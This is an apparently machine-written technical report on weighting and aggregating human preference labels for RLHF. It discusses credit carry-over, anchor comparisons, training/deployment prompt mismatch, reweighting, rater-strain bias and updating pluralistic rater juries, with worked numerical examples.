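| Second batch | Votes on each trivial comparison in the first batch | Votes in the second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (gaps 8, 4, 1, 1) | 2.2 | 10.6, 5.3, 1.3, 1.3 |
| Easy (gaps 1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.2 | 6.0 on each |

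If credits carry over and the second batch is hard, the deposit gets 2.4 times the votes of a first-batch poem, which is short of 4 but better than the 0.9 under separate budgets. If the second batch is easy, carrying credits over is worse than keeping separate budgets, because two equally trivial batches get very different numbers of votes. It would help if the developer told raters roughly what share of future prompts will be hard, assuming the developer knows.

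Raters can also hoard credits for worse reasons, such as pushing a political slant. A rater who saved the credits from ten easy batches, 820 in all, could cast 28.6 votes on one contested comparison, up from 9.1 with a single batch's credits. The quadratic rule limits the damage because ten times the credits give her only about three times the votes, whereas a linear rule would give her ten times as many. If the developer keeps only the winner of each comparison, the rater has another reason to wait until others have run out of credits. A cap of two batches' credits would limit her to 12.8 votes, but raters who reached the cap during a long easy stretch would go back to spending credits on trivial comparisons.

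Storable votes raise the same problem. *Perpetual Voting* (2021) points out that they produce fair outcomes only if voters save and spend strategically. It studies rules that spare voters this planning by using the history of past decisions. But these rules take approvals as input, so they would not record how strongly a rater prefers an answer. On credits, Ball and Kattwinkel cite a 2021 result by Gorokh and colleagues that artificial currencies can approximate charges in real money, with errors that depend on how long the scheme runs. The students studied by Casella and colleagues did reasonably well with saved votes, but no published study appears to have let raters of AI outputs carry credits between batches.

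### Repeating comparisons as anchors

The developer could also put some of the same comparisons in every batch and use them to convert votes to a common scale, as exam boards use shared questions to compare papers of different difficulty. Suppose the deposit comparison appears again alongside the four trivial ones, and the rater casts 8.1 votes on it and 2 on each of the others. She gave it 4 votes in the earlier batch, so the developer divides the new votes by 8.1/4, and each trivial comparison comes out at 1, as it should.

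Anchors can also show that a quota is outdated. If raters start rating an anchor as weak after rating it as strong for months, they are probably running short of strong claims.

The method requires a rater's preference on the anchor to stay the same, and it gives her a new way to cheat. If she recognises the deposit comparison and casts only 2 votes on it, she has 78 credits left, enough for 4.4 votes on each of the others. The developer then divides her votes by 2/4, so each trivial comparison counts as 8.8 votes. Using many anchors and disguising them would make cheating harder. Several anchors would also average out some of the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found when people scored similar prompts twice. Nobody appears to have tested anchors with budgeted votes.

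### Training on one mix of prompts and deploying on another

Votes on a common scale can still produce the wrong model if users send different prompts from the ones raters saw. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows that pooled RLHF matches following a random rater and is strategyproof without random errors, but both results require training and deployment to have the same mix of queries. Voting separately on each deployment query is strategyproof for any mix, but a developer has to know the mix to compress those votes into one model correctly.

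The guarantees for the median rule and for Whitfill and Slocum's prices require good coverage instead, so they can hold when the two mixes differ.

In the following example, the mix of queries differs between training and deployment, but every other assumption behind the pooled RLHF result holds. Ten raters care about warmth and brevity and make no errors. In half the training queries, answer A is warmer than answer B by 1, and in the other half it is both warmer and briefer by 1. In deployment, A differs from B only in being briefer by 1.

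| Raters | Warmth weight | Brevity weight | Training: A warmer | Training: A warmer and briefer | Deployment: A briefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | A | A | A |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | B | B | A |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | A | B | B |
| Share for A | | | 60% | 40% | 80% |

Eight of the ten raters like brevity, and the average weight on it is +0.4. But those eight care more about warmth, so they vote the same way on both training queries. Only the two who dislike brevity change their vote. Support for A therefore falls from 60% to 40% when A is also briefer, and the reward model learns a brevity weight of −0.81. In deployment it picks the briefer answer 31% of the time, whereas a model trained on the deployment queries would pick it 80% of the time. Average welfare is 0.08 lower than if a coin toss chose the answers, but with the model trained on deployment queries it would be 0.12 higher.

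Honesty also stops being the best strategy. Suppose one of the first four raters votes for the colder answer in the warmth-only query, even though she prefers the warmer one by 3. Support for A in that query falls to 50%, the inferred brevity weight rises to −0.41, and the model picks the briefer answer 40% of the time. She gains from this lie, which would have left her worse off if the mixes had matched.

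### Reweighting towards deployment

The usual correction is to multiply each label's weight by how common its kind of query is in deployment, divided by how common it is in training. This does not help in the example, because the data contain no queries where A is only briefer, and the model already fits both kinds of training query exactly. If such queries instead made up 5% of training and 90% of deployment, the weights of their labels would be multiplied by 18 and the weights of the others by about 0.1. By the standard formula for weighted surveys, 10,000 labels would then carry about as much information as 620 equally weighted ones. Collecting new labels on the missing prompts may well be cheaper than relying on such heavy reweighting.

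The developer also has to know what users will ask. Wojtowicz and colleagues list this among their limitations, and their own tests didn't examine a mismatch. They do derive how deployed welfare changes when the developer gives slightly more weight to one rater's labels on one query. The effect is the product of two numbers:

- how much more often the rater chooses A than the pooled model does
- how much average welfare in deployment rises when training pushes the model towards A on that query

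In ordinary pooled training, these effects average to zero, but individual effects can be positive or negative. Giving more weight to the positive ones raises welfare, at least for small changes. But the developer can find them only by knowing both the raters' average preferences and the deployment mix, and a developer who knew both could train on them directly.

Researchers have tested reweighting on a related problem, where the prompts stay the same but the model's answers change during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses importance weights to refit the reward model towards the current model's answers. The reward model became more accurate on those answers without new labels, and training reached a higher final reward than with the standard method, which stagnated. No published study appears to have reweighted human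 comparisons towards deployment prompts and then measured how satisfied people were with the result.

### Reward models on unfamiliar prompts

Recent experiments suggest that changing the prompts matters in practice, though they measure accuracy or reward scores instead of welfare. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training a family of reasoning models, found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's own data often made RLHF unstable and sometimes made training collapse. The team therefore trained only on prompts from the reward model's dataset. They also left out mathematics, where automatic checks are more reliable, after early runs that included it lowered scores by 2% on AIME25, a mathematics benchmark. Larger reward models handled unfamiliar answers better. Restricting the prompts keeps training stable, but users will still ask about the subjects the developer left out.

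How well a reward model holds up also depends on what changes. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares reward models that output a score with ones that derive it from a language model's own probabilities, as DPO does. When both were trained on the same general chat data, the DPO-style models were less robust to changes in wording but did as well or better when the subject changed. A developer who expects new subjects could therefore reach the wrong conclusion from a test that only rephrases old prompts.

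*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its method, trained on the Reddit-style prompts in SHP, still outperformed the alternatives on a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset and on a set of malicious prompts. However, another reward model graded the answers, and it may also be less reliable on unfamiliar prompts.

For systems already in use, the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores and looking for answers that score unusually high but do badly on independent checks. It also advises recording the aggregation method, thresholds and scaling with each version of the reward model. For weighted feedback, that record should include the budget and quota in force when raters gave each label, because without them nobody can later work out how much each vote counted.

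### When the raters' state changes

Asking raters again is the most direct remedy, but the new answers may differ because the raters have changed rather than the tasks. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained strain shifts what raters prefer. They suspect it leads raters to favour replies that offer immediate emotional validation and are slow to turn to practical advice. The strain could come from distressing prompts in the comparisons or carry over from other work, such as labelling abusive content.

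In their model, if a fraction f of labels comes from raters under strain, and strain makes those raters δ more likely to choose A, the overall share for A rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, a 50% share becomes 53%, and the fitted gap rises from 0 to 0.12. If the developer then trains with a β of 5 and the original model gave both answers equally often, the trained model picks A about 65% of the time.

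More raters don't remove this shift, and shared conditions make it harder to detect. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between labels within a group is 0.1. They then provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. The standard error on a share near 50% rises from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points, far too large to detect a change of 3. All these figures are illustrative, and the evidence for each step of the argument varies:

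| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Content moderators and safety labellers often work under sustained strain | Studies and press reports document it |
| People who compare chatbot replies work under similar strain | Little direct evidence |
| Strain changes which replies they prefer | Conjecture |
| Raters who share conditions shift together | Conjecture; nobody has measured the correlation |
| The shift changes finished models | Follows if the earlier claims hold; size unknown |

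The proposed audit examines models instead of raters. It uses 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases, and collects at least five replies per prompt from each model. Software measures features such as how early a reply validates the user's feelings and the ratio (validating sentences + 1) / (redirecting sentences + 1). A reply with three validating sentences and no redirecting ones scores 4, and a reply with two of each scores 1. If the hypothesis is right, scores will be high on distressing prompts and ordinary on neutral ones.

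Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have planned a pilot on three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, but report no results. They acknowledge that the pilot can only check whether the measurements work. A company might have chosen a comforting style, so even a clear pattern in the replies wouldn't show that strain caused it.

A developer with its own labelling records can run a better test. If strain affects raters' choices, they should drift within a session as distressing prompts accumulate, even after accounting for topic, model version and changes to the instructions. Better still, the developer could randomly place the same comparison before or after a block of such prompts, which would estimate δ directly. That experiment would need to protect raters' welfare, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call for ethical review of any study that induces stress. Checking the reward model against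 held-out labels from the same raters wouldn't reveal the shift, because those labels would contain it too.

### Updating a jury of raters

Values can also change for good reasons, and then the developer should follow them. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a way to do this without collecting a whole new dataset. The developer learns a small set of scoring functions that all raters share, and represents each rater by the weight she gives each function. The resulting individual reward models form a jury. For each request, the system writes several candidate replies, each juror model ranks them, and a voting rule picks one.

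To update the jury, the developer asks new people a subset of the original questions. The scoring functions stay fixed, so the developer only has to learn the new people's weights. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons per person were enough. The developer has to choose questions on which values may have changed, since a question that everyone still answers the same way provides no new information.

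Freedman tested the idea on simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, giving each period the weights she assumed it placed on six moral values, such as equality and authority. The estimated reward models ordered 86 to 91% of reply pairs the same way as the simulated raters' true preferences. Juries of 30 then chose replies to three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, under four voting rules. The four rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but on only one of three questions when the jury mixed all three centuries.

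Adding people to a panel may not be enough to update its choices, as the mixed jury shows. Its most frequent winner never matched the 21st-century jury's choice on any question under any of the four voting rules. Under instant-runoff voting, Freedman's main rule, it always matched the 16th-century jury's choice. The 16th-century jurors agreed with each other much more than the other jurors did, which probably helped them win.

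A developer therefore has to retire old jurors as well as recruit new ones. Freedman proposes a sliding window that keeps only jurors from the last ω rounds of recruitment, and bounds the distance between the jury's values and the current population's by the sum of three errors:

- **Estimation:** the average error in the jurors' fitted weights.
- **Sampling:** the error from using a limited number of jurors.
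- **Staleness:** at most (ω − 1) × δ / 2, where δ now stands for the most that the population's values can move between rounds.

If δ is 0.02, a window of 5 rounds adds at most 0.04 and a window of 11 adds at most 0.10. A longer window keeps more jurors, which slowly reduces the sampling error. With six scoring functions, the expected rate implies that halving the sampling-error part of the bound takes about 32 times as many jurors. The best window depends on δ, which a developer can only estimate from past rounds.

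The method has two further limits for weighted feedback. First, jurors submit rankings, so a juror who cared ten times as much about everything would cast the same ballot. The developer can't simply infer how strongly a juror cares from the size of the fitted weights, because a rater who answers very consistently also gets large weights. Second, the bound measures error only within the original scoring functions. If people start to care about something those functions don't capture, the jury can miss it entirely while the bound stays small. The developer would then have to collect enough new comparisons to learn the functions again.
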